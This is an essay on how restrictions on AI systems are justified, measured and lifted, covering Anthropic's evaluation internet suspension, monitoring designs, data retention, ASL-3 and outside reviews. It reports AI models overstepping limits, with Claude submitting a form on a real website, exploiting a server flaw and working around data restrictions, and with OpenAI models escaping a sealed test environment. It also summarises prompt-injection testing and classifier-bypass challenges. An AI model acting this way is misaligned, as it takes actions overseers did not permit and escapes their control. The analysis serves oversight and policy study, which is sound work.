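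More problems emerged in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those that did not involve hacking.

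The technical reason for this broader limit is plausible. Anthropic had built the August classifier to catch attempts to escape a test or get online unexpectedly. An agent that fills in a form on a website it is allowed to visit is doing neither, and most forms are harmless. Detecting the wrong submission depends on what the evaluator meant the agent to do, which is much like the problem of consent in auto mode.

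Customers' agents could still use the live web. This difference is partly justified, because evaluators often remove a model's cyber safeguards and run the same difficult task thousands of times, which gives it many chances to do something reckless. That justifies a stricter rule for hacking tests, but it is a weaker reason to disconnect an ordinary evaluation in which the model has the same safeguards as a customer's agent. Anthropic also had less to lose from a broad rule for evaluations, since it would not switch off any customer's product.

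Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic will keep internet access suspended for its AI evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents. No test could provide a literal guarantee. Anthropic could more realistically be required to plant out-of-scope tasks among ordinary ones and show that its monitors stop nearly all the wrong actions before they reach a real website. It would also have to show that the monitors let enough legitimate runs continue for the evaluations to be useful.

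Anthropic has stated the suspension's purpose but doesn't appear to have published a required detection rate, so outsiders can't check whether the conditions for lifting it have been met. The company also doesn't appear to have announced the return of internet access by early December, eight weeks after the suspension. Eight weeks is too short to suggest habit, particularly since the company restarted its cyber evaluations in August once new safeguards were in place. It had also resumed most of the training it paused that summer, while keeping some high-risk training environments offline until staff could review them.

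Tests of AI agents still need monitoring when they run in isolation, because the isolation can fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. Anthropic responded to the disclosure partly by strengthening the isolation of its own tests.

### How OpenAI limits its own agents

OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) compares this with Anthropic's system, which blocks a suspicious action before the model can go further. The delay could matter a great deal, because an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in half an hour.

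A slower system has advantages too. It can examine a whole series of actions, some of which look innocent alone, and staff can dismiss a false alarm without interrupting the work. The two approaches catch different mistakes, so a company could reasonably use both. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the two companies were pausing some training and slowing some releases in response to the summer's incidents, but that neither had halted development.

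OpenAI has also moved towards automatic approval for customers. Its programming agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode similar to Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios on both, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode.

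With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. If the ten attempts at each scenario usually turned out the same way, there were effectively only 72 independent tests, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

When the same experiment was run without these checks, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against OpenAI's model. Auto mode had little effect on these attacks because the Claude models resisted almost all of them without it. Removing the automatic check would thus have reduced protection much more for Codex users than for Claude Code users. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before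 the results came out, which could change the comparison.

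## Workplace bans and data-retention rules

Employers and schools also restrict AI, often because they fear losing control of confidential data. That problem is specific enough for a supplier to fix, and once it does, outsiders can see how long the customer takes to change its rule. The roles were reversed with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, where the supplier insisted on keeping the data and the customers objected.

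| Restriction | Complaint | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House ban on Copilot, March 2024 | Data might reach cloud services the House hadn't approved | Microsoft's government version, December 2024 | Tests from June 2025, wider use from September 2025 |
| Samsung ban on outside chatbots, May 2023 | Staff had uploaded source code | OpenAI's promise not to train on business customers' chats, April 2023 | Partly relaxed by May 2025, officially reopened in June 2026 |
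| New York City schools' block on ChatGPT, December 2022 | Harm to learning, unsafe or inaccurate answers | None | Reversed in May 2023 |
| New York City schools' limits for younger pupils, September 2026 | No independent evidence of benefit | None so far | Review due after one year |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, June 2026 | Some misuse shows only across many requests | Storage controlled by the customer, announced in September 2026 | Some customers exempted before the remedy was ready |

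### The House of Representatives and Copilot

The US House banned its staff from using Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in March 2024. According to Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024), the House's cybersecurity office saw a threat of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". The ban covered only the commercial version, and administrators promised to evaluate a government version when Microsoft released one. In June 2023, they had similarly banned the free version of ChatGPT but allowed limited use of the paid one.

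Microsoft had hoped to release its government tools in the summer of 2024, then aimed for October, and released the government version of Copilot on 13 December. In the Microsoft blog post *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th*, DanNarloch (2024) explains that this version keeps data inside the boundary that government security rules require. Microsoft responded directly to the House's complaint by turning web search off by default, because a search could carry sensitive information outside that boundary.

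House technical staff began testing Copilot in June 2025. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that on 17 September the House announced it would offer up to 6,000 licences for a year, with "heightened legal and data protections". If the House adopted the government version, it took six months to start testing that version and nine months to adopt it. Microsoft's delay accounts for nearly half of the ban's 18 months. It may account for more, because Microsoft had scheduled a second, free government version for April 2025, and some public-sector customers were still waiting for it in May.

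The House's review process probably explains much of the remaining delay. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that every new tool goes through the same security assessment, however low its risk. By Wilson's account, approval often takes more than a year and some applications never get a formal reply, so nine months was fairly quick. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff to use AI, and was asking for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and create a faster route for low-risk tools. A slow queue is an organisational cause of delay rather than a technical one, but it isn't self-reinforcing, since more reviewers would shorten it.

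There were also financial and political reasons for adoption. AI companies were offering the government their services for $1, and Speaker Mike Johnson promised "extraordinary savings". FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) quotes him as saying the decision showed that the US "can and must win the AI race". It also describes an internal review of more than two years, in which dozens of House offices tried ChatGPT. The review began before the ban, so the $1 offers can't have prompted it, though they may have helped bring it to a close.

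The House has since allowed much wider use of AI. Its administrators supported recommendations for 15 AI services in the first half of 2026, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). By August, staff in both chambers could use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and House staff could also use Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Congress as having adopted AI "quickly, broadly and with little oversight". That is compatible with Wilson's complaint, because an organisation can be slow to approve a tool and then oversee its use loosely.

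Wilson gives another example from Congress of a demand that no current AI system can meet. The acting Librarian of Congress had said that the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members, couldn't accept a single invented fact or bad citation from AI. The service has tested AI for summarising bills for years, yet thousands of bills still have no summary. A fairer test would compare the AI's error rate with that of human staff, and count the harm done by having no summary.

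### Samsung's three-year ban

Samsung Electronics banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar services in May 2023. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that one employee had uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting so that ChatGPT could write the minutes. OpenAI could use such material to train its models, so Samsung's secrets might have appeared in answers to other users.

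The week before the ban, OpenAI had said it would exclude business subscribers' conversations from training by default. That solved only part of the problem, because the source code would still be on another company's servers. Samsung called its ban temporary and promised to build its own tools for work such as translation and summarising documents.

Samsung loosened its ban gradually. By May 2025, several Samsung companies had given some staff access to ChatGPT under separate security procedures, mainly in departments that worked with AI rather than on product development (Farooqui, 2025). In April and May 2026, Samsung tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees, and on 12 June it opened all three to its consumer products division. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for all Samsung Electronics staff in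 Korea. That includes the chip division, where an employee had leaked source code in 2023.

Some of the safeguards address the original complaint. The business version of ChatGPT lets Samsung control who has access and how the service handles data. Samsung also gives access only to employees who have completed security training, according to Digital Today. That training is relevant because the 2023 leaks happened when staff pasted in material they shouldn't have, but Samsung could have provided it in 2023. The company chose the services partly through a survey that measured employees' preferences, not the risk of leaks. Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* reports that Samsung was still building a security framework when it opened access.

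Competition probably influenced the date more. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) links the reopening to a recent call by Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, for the company to adopt AI faster. *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'* (Song, 2026) describes similar demands from the heads of the rival groups SK and LG. Samsung also supplies memory chips for OpenAI's data centres, so it had a business relationship to protect.

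Samsung's own AI system, Gauss, may have prolonged the ban by giving staff an alternative, which made the ban less disruptive and gave managers less reason to review it. As outside models improved, the ban would have held staff back more, but staff who couldn't use those models at work couldn't easily show how much they were missing. Samsung is keeping Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems, which is a sensible reason to have it but not to forbid all other AI systems.

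SK Hynix, a memory-chip maker like Samsung, was still restricting outside AI agents in June 2026. Its chief executive planned to introduce outside services gradually, starting with work unrelated to "national core technologies". This approach would have suited Samsung in 2023. A marketing translator doesn't handle chip designs, so the leaks were a weak reason to ban chatbots in marketing for as long as in the laboratories.

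The House and Samsung made news partly because they changed their minds, so their cases don't show how many organisations still have such bans. Axios reported in 2024 that many companies had blocked consumer chatbots for fear of leaks, and that many were considering or buying business versions. A useful survey would ask companies that still have a ban whether it covers business versions, when they last reviewed it, and what they would need from a supplier to lift it. A ban would more likely be a habit if the company had never assessed a business version than if it had tested one and found a leak.

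### New York City schools

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in December 2022, after schools asked it to, according to Government Technology. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that officials cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about safety and accuracy. Schools could still request access, as they could for YouTube and Netflix.

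The head of the school system, David Banks, reversed the policy in May 2023. In an article for Chalkbeat, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers. He also argued that pupils would need to understand AI in their working lives (Education Week, 2023). He didn't attribute the change to any improvement in ChatGPT, which could still invent facts and write a pupil's essay.

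Neither decision was based on evidence about learning. ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks when the department blocked it, so nobody could have measured its effect over a school year. Banks's argument about pupils' future jobs was reasonable, but using a chatbot could prepare them for work and still make them worse at writing.

In September 2026 New York City introduced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade (roughly age 14). It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high-school pupils can take part in supervised trials of five AI programs. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and the city allows exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English.

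In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle-school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. A lack of good evidence for a benefit can justify making a supplier show that its product helps children before a school uses it, even though it isn't evidence of harm. One state senator at the event was glad that officials weren't waiting for a decade of research, as they had with smartphones.

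Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that the New York policy and a broader moratorium in Los Angeles both grew out of parents' concerns about technology in schools. One New York council member had received dozens of complaints about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. Parents and campaigners had asked for a two-year moratorium, but Mamdani chose one year so that the city could evaluate the results and extend or amend the policy.

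That evaluation may not reveal much about younger pupils. The trials take place in high schools, and a program that helps a 16-year-old analyse a novel may be useless or harmful to an eight-year-old. The city also introduced limits on screen time along with the AI moratorium, so if younger pupils' reading improves this year, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

The 2026 policy therefore gives more weight to evidence about learning than the earlier block on ChatGPT or its reversal did, but mostly leaves that evidence to be collected later. Its exceptions fit its stated purpose, because a pupil who types by eye movement would lose far more from a screen-time limit than a classmate would, and a teacher who plans a lesson with AI isn't avoiding the work of learning to read.

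### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days of data

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule revived the worry that had led the House and Samsung to ban chatbots. The rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept none of a customer's data, and customers could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). A bank with such an agreement had to accept 30 days' retention or use an older model. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log each time a person viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

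The technical argument for retaining requests is sound. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and each borderline request is independent evidence that doubles the odds that an account is an attacker's. After one such request, the chance is about 1 in 50,000, far too low to justify an investigation. After ten it is about 1 in 100, and after 15 about 1 in 4. A system that deletes every request immediately can't combine this evidence, so its estimate never rises above 1 in 50,000.

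The same reasoning helps Anthropic catch people using a customer's stolen login details. One request from a stolen account may look normal, but a week of requests looks nothing like the customer's usual work.

Anthropic could in principle keep a running score for each account and delete the conversations. But if it discovered a new jailbreak, it couldn't search earlier conversations to see who had used it. Forrester says the rule's purposes include detecting novel attacks and new jailbreaks and reducing false positives. Those purposes require the conversations themselves.

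### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, allows Anthropic to monitor customers' data without owning the storage. In its fullest form, the customer keeps the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan it and send any alerts to the customer's staff. The systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological attacks and for signs of stolen login details, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

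Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

Anthropic based the design on what customers told it. Many of them have to notify their own clients and change contracts when another company starts storing their data. Some also handle legal files or reports on drug safety that only authorised staff may read. The customers already monitored their employees for misconduct, so they objected less to monitoring than to an outsider keeping and reading the records.

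The system works best when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen account, because the customer then has a strong reason to act on an alert. It works less well when the people receiving the alert are involved in the misuse. An attacker who used stolen accounts at several companies would leave traces in several separate stores, and Anthropic hasn't explained publicly how far its systems can combine those traces.

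### Zero retention before the replacement was ready

Anthropic made an interim offer of zero retention and later extended it to Fable 5.2. The company therefore didn't consider 30 days' retention essential for every customer, even on the model for which it had introduced the rule.

Anthropic can defend the exemption on grounds of risk. Its *Covered Models* limits the exemption to organisations the company accepts as eligible, mainly for their own internal business applications. Suppose, for illustration, that these customers send 5% of all traffic and misuse the model a tenth as often as everyone else. Exempting them would leave about 0.5% of the misuse outside the monitoring. A rule can therefore be necessary for most traffic but nearly useless for some of it. Anthropic also keeps its real-time classifiers running for exempt customers.

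This defence raises the question of why Anthropic didn't exempt the same customers in June, when it could have made the same calculation. Twelve weeks of retained data may have since shown that misuse by large, regulated companies was rare, though Anthropic hasn't published a figure. Its announcement also mentions the theft of business customers' login details, which is a danger even when a company's own staff are honest.

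The exemption is also meant to be temporary. Anthropic may have been willing to miss some attacks for a few months, but not for years, and it can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. Without stored conversations, however, it is less likely to find the slow, scattered attacks that the rule was meant to catch, and would depend more on its real-time classifiers, the customer or a victim to notice them.

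Commercial pressure is the main rival explanation. The Stack reports that the retention rule had put off some business customers, and that OpenAI had introduced similar customer-controlled storage in August. Anthropic described the change as a response to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards" in its Fable 5.1 announcement, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's August launch probably didn't inspire the whole design, since Anthropic could hardly have consulted more than 100 customers in a few weeks. OpenAI's move could more easily explain why Anthropic offered zero retention immediately instead of asking customers to wait.

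In late November, Anthropic still retained data for 30 days by default on all the Fable models and still described zero retention as a transition to the new system. Anthropic could show how much the rule had been needed by publishing how many serious attacks it found between June and August that it would have missed without the retained data, and how many of those came from accounts it later exempted.

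## Writing a restriction so that it can be tested and lifted

Many restrictions are hard to judge because the company never wrote down what would end them. Whoever imposes a restriction can avoid this by writing a short notice on the day it starts. The notice should do seven things:

1. *Name the harm.* "Misuse" is too vague. Two people who read the notice should usually agree whether a particular request could lead to the harm.
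2. *Name the missing technical capability.* If the real reason is a law, a contract or the company's reputation, the notice should give that reason instead, because better technology won't remove it.
3. *Choose a measurement* that would show the capability has arrived, and record today's result.
4. *Set the lifting condition* as a result on that measurement.
5. *Set a review date.* Organisations add safety rules more easily than they remove them, and seldom demand evidence for adding one, so somebody has to put the review in the calendar.
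6. *Choose an owner who did not write the rule.* The author of a rule has a reputation to defend. A sales manager would have the opposite bias, so the owner should answer for both wrong blocks and misses.
7. *Plan a reversible trial* before removing the restriction completely.

A reviewer of an old rule can fill in the same notice. If nobody can say what the harm was, the reviewer should look for one before abolishing the rule.

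### A complete notice

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses all questions about laboratory work with viruses unless it has verified the user. *Every detail and figure in this notice is invented.*

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | From 1 March 2027, unverified users get no answers about laboratory work with viruses. Questions about symptoms, vaccines and school biology are unaffected. |
| Harm | Somebody with basic scientific training gets step-by-step help in making a virus more dangerous. |
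| Missing capability | A classifier that separates such help from ordinary laboratory questions |
| Latest measurement | The current classifier misses 60 of 1,000 harmful test requests and wrongly blocks 4% of harmless virology questions. |
| Lifting condition | A new classifier misses no more than 12 of 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly blocks no more than 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. An outside laboratory writes the requests and keeps them secret. |
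| Cost of the restriction | About 200,000 harmless questions blocked each month |
| Other reasons | None. No law or contract requires the restriction. |
| Review date | 1 September 2027, or within 30 days of a classifier passing the test |
| Owner | The head of customer research, who did not write the rule. The safety director can object, and the chief executive then decides. |
| Trial | For 30 days the new classifier runs in the background while the ban stays in place. It then replaces the ban for 5% of unverified users for 60 days. |
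| Grounds for stopping the trial | A tester finds a jailbreak that works on most of the harmful requests. Staff restore the ban within an hour. |
| If nobody carries out the review | The ban continues, the company announces that the review is late, and the board takes over after 30 days. |

The limit of 12 misses allows for luck. The company is willing to accept a true miss rate of up to 2%, which would mean about 20 misses in 1,000 requests. But a classifier that bad would still miss 12 or fewer about 4% of the time by chance. A fairly good classifier, with a true miss rate of 1%, would fail the test about 21% of the time. The company could reduce that risk by using more test requests.

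If the classifier passes and replaces the ban, the number of harmless questions blocked should fall from 200,000 a month to about 2,000 or fewer. The company could then compare that estimate with the number actually blocked.

The trial can't show that the new classifier stops attackers. It would cover about 20,000 questions in 60 days, so if one question in 100,000 came from somebody planning an attack, the trial would probably include none. It can reveal wrongly blocked questions, breakdowns and confusing messages, but the evidence about attacks has to come from the tests. The trial is also partly irreversible, because staff can restore the ban in an hour but can't take back an answer. For a more dangerous subject, the company should start with users it has vetted.

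### Did Anthropic ever lower its ASL-3 protections?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it "could not rule out the need" because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests.

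Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the danger threshold. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo that the company could return to the more permissive ASL-2 (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Anthropic doesn't appear to have lifted its ASL-3 safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been working to improve them since it introduced them. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed very strong biological safeguards among the company's costly safety measures. He said that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons.

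Anthropic never got the evidence it needed to lower the protections. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

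The ASL-3 announcement does well on the first item in the notice. It describes the harm precisely, as sustained help with weapons beyond what people could get without language models, and adds that the safeguards aren't meant to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also states what could end the restriction, but gives no figure, review date or named owner. Anthropic's report on the safeguards explains that it was difficult to set a precise target for how robust they should be.

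Anthropic could lower the protections only if it showed that a danger was absent, which gets harder as models improve. The long duration of ASL-3 is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic kept it out of habit. Still, the company could have said before the laboratory trial which results would count as reassuring.

A restriction can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had missed, and raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". A notice should therefore also require regular tests that the restriction still works.

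### A promise dropped without a technical advance

Anthropic's original scaling policy, from 2023, made conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would need stricter safeguards before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding public goals, and regular reports on the remaining risks.

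Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had expected to need for later models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

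None of these reasons is an improvement in safeguards, and two are technical problems that remained unsolved. Anthropic had changed its view of what it could usefully promise on its own. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard was a reason to hold a model back. The company now reports the gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, but doesn't promise to stop until it has closed that gap.

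The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the new policy for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can do much more to raise the industry's standards if it stays among the leading developers. On that view, a company that stops alone loses influence while less careful rivals continue.

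This argument may be right, but it would justify dropping almost any promise that turned out to be burdensome. Perrigo already noted in 2025 that the policy was voluntary, that Anthropic judged its own compliance, and that critics feared companies would abandon such policies when they mattered most.

Anthropic had left the requirements for its higher safety levels largely undefined. To its credit, it rejected the option of defining them in a way that was easy to meet, and it explained the change publicly. But leaving the requirements undefined had made the original promise hard to test. A notice for a restriction of this kind should specify what happens if the company can't meet the condition at all, and who decides.

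### When rivals don't match the safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows it to loosen safeguards in some cases after a rival's release, and Google DeepMind once said that its own safeguards might depend on what others adopted. Either policy could weaken safeguards even if nobody had solved the technical problem.

A rival's release is a safety reason to lift a restriction only if people can now get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A notice can include this as a second condition for lifting the restriction. In the virology example, the company might review the ban early if an outside laboratory finds that a public model answers most of the harmful test requests in equal detail.

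OpenAI's clause comes closer to this than Google DeepMind's former statement did, because OpenAI first has to judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. Outsiders could check that judgement more easily if OpenAI had to publish the evidence behind it. Removing such a clause doesn't remove the competitive pressure, and a company with no published conditions might explain less when it responds to that pressure.

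### Who can check the figures?

A company that writes its own test, marks it and keeps the results secret is asking the public to trust it. The non-profit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its experience shows how much an outside review depends on the terms of access.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. The review used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards were good. They doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher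 risk.

The internal report included examples, omitted from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could easily have been too reassured. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

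Anthropic had announced better terms five days earlier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require some redactions.

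METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

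A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused to provide the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the new access began that METR couldn't do the job because it was too small, some of its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could take back any authority it gave. METR discloses the ties, but it has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Gyges's objection about power is stronger, since METR can publish a disagreement but can't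 make Anthropic change anything.

Checking an access restriction should mean revealing fewer secrets than checking the speed of research. A reviewer could confirm that a classifier missed 11 of 1,000 harmful requests without revealing the requests or how the company trained the classifier. That result would do little to help a rival build a better model, so commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to redact it.

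### A legal process with published grounds

Toh and Jain describe three ways to decide who may use a powerful AI system. Developers can decide for themselves, which is fast but means that nobody independent verifies the decision. Lawmakers can set thresholds, which have authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies how restricted each system should be, using published criteria and the developer's evidence. If the developer hasn't shown that its safeguards work, the body could place the system under stricter rules until the developer does.

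This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable when a mistake could be disastrous. But "temporarily" could last a long time if the body has too few reviewers, as the office that assesses software for Congress does. A law should therefore specify what evidence the developer must provide and set a deadline for the body's decision.

Governments should also have to explain the restrictions they impose. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 cited national security without giving details, so outsiders couldn't tell what would satisfy the government. A law could require officials to state publicly what harm they fear, what kind of evidence they have and what condition must be met for the order to be lifted. If publishing the evidence would help attackers, officials could show it to a judge or an independent evaluator instead.

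A law can require a government to publish its grounds for a restriction without making it very hard to act. Calvin objected that a draft AI bill from Anthropic seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a dangerous model. A law could let officials impose a short restriction based on modest evidence and require stronger evidence for each extension.

### The case against easy removal

An automatic expiry date can end a rule that works. If the rule's owner leaves the company in August and nobody carries out the September review, the filter could switch off even though the danger hasn't changed. Opponents could also end the rule by delaying the review.

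Whether a rule should lapse by default depends on the harm from each mistake, as with the threshold for a classifier. Let q be the probability that the rule is still needed, K the harm from keeping it unnecessarily and L the harm from losing it wrongly. Letting it lapse is better when

q < K / (K + L).

If losing a useful rule is ten times as bad as keeping a useless one, the rule should lapse when there is less than about a 9% chance that it's still needed. If losing it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. A ban on rude jokes could therefore expire automatically, while a virology filter should stay in place until somebody decides to remove it. This is why, under the virology notice, a late review goes to the board instead of ending the ban.

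Keeping the rule by default may turn the review into a formality. A manager who must renew 50 rules every six months will probably start approving them without reading them, much as programmers came to do with their agents' requests. The company can test for this by including a rule it already knows is obsolete. It can also schedule fewer reviews and concentrate on the restrictions that block the largest amount of harmless work.

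A company can also game a published threshold. In the virology example, a classifier with a 2% miss rate has only a 4% chance of passing the test. If the company can try ten times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one pass rises to about one in three. The outside laboratory should therefore record every attempt and either limit the number or make the test harder each time. Keeping the questions secret stops the company from training the classifier on them.

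A result near a threshold is also easy to describe flatteringly. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic would have told readers more by publishing the estimate and its margin of error than by saying which side of two it was on.

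Someone who wants to keep a restriction can also set the threshold so high that no system could meet it. The notice should therefore explain why the company chose its figure and compare that figure with what human staff or existing products achieve.

Lifting conditions are hardest to write for rare catastrophes. It would take about 3,000 years without an attack to show with 95% confidence, from that record alone, that the annual chance of one is below 1 in 1,000. A lifting condition for this kind of harm therefore can't depend on the incident record.

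The condition for lifting a restriction can be based on how hard an attack would be. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. A company could wait to relax a broader ban until skilled testers need, say, 200 hours to succeed.

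That measurement has its own weaknesses. The classifiers Anthropic put into service were smaller than the ones it tested in its challenge and were meant to block fewer requests by mistake, so they may have been easier to defeat. Attackers also learn, so a barrier that takes 200 hours to break this year may take 20 next year. The company would have to repeat the test after lifting the ban and be ready to restore the ban.

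For a few restrictions, nobody yet knows what measurement would be convincing. The company should admit this in the notice instead of inventing a figure. It can still name the harm and the restriction's owner, set a review date, and state how much it will spend on finding a better test. If it has spent nothing by that date, outsiders will have some reason to think the restriction remains out of habit.
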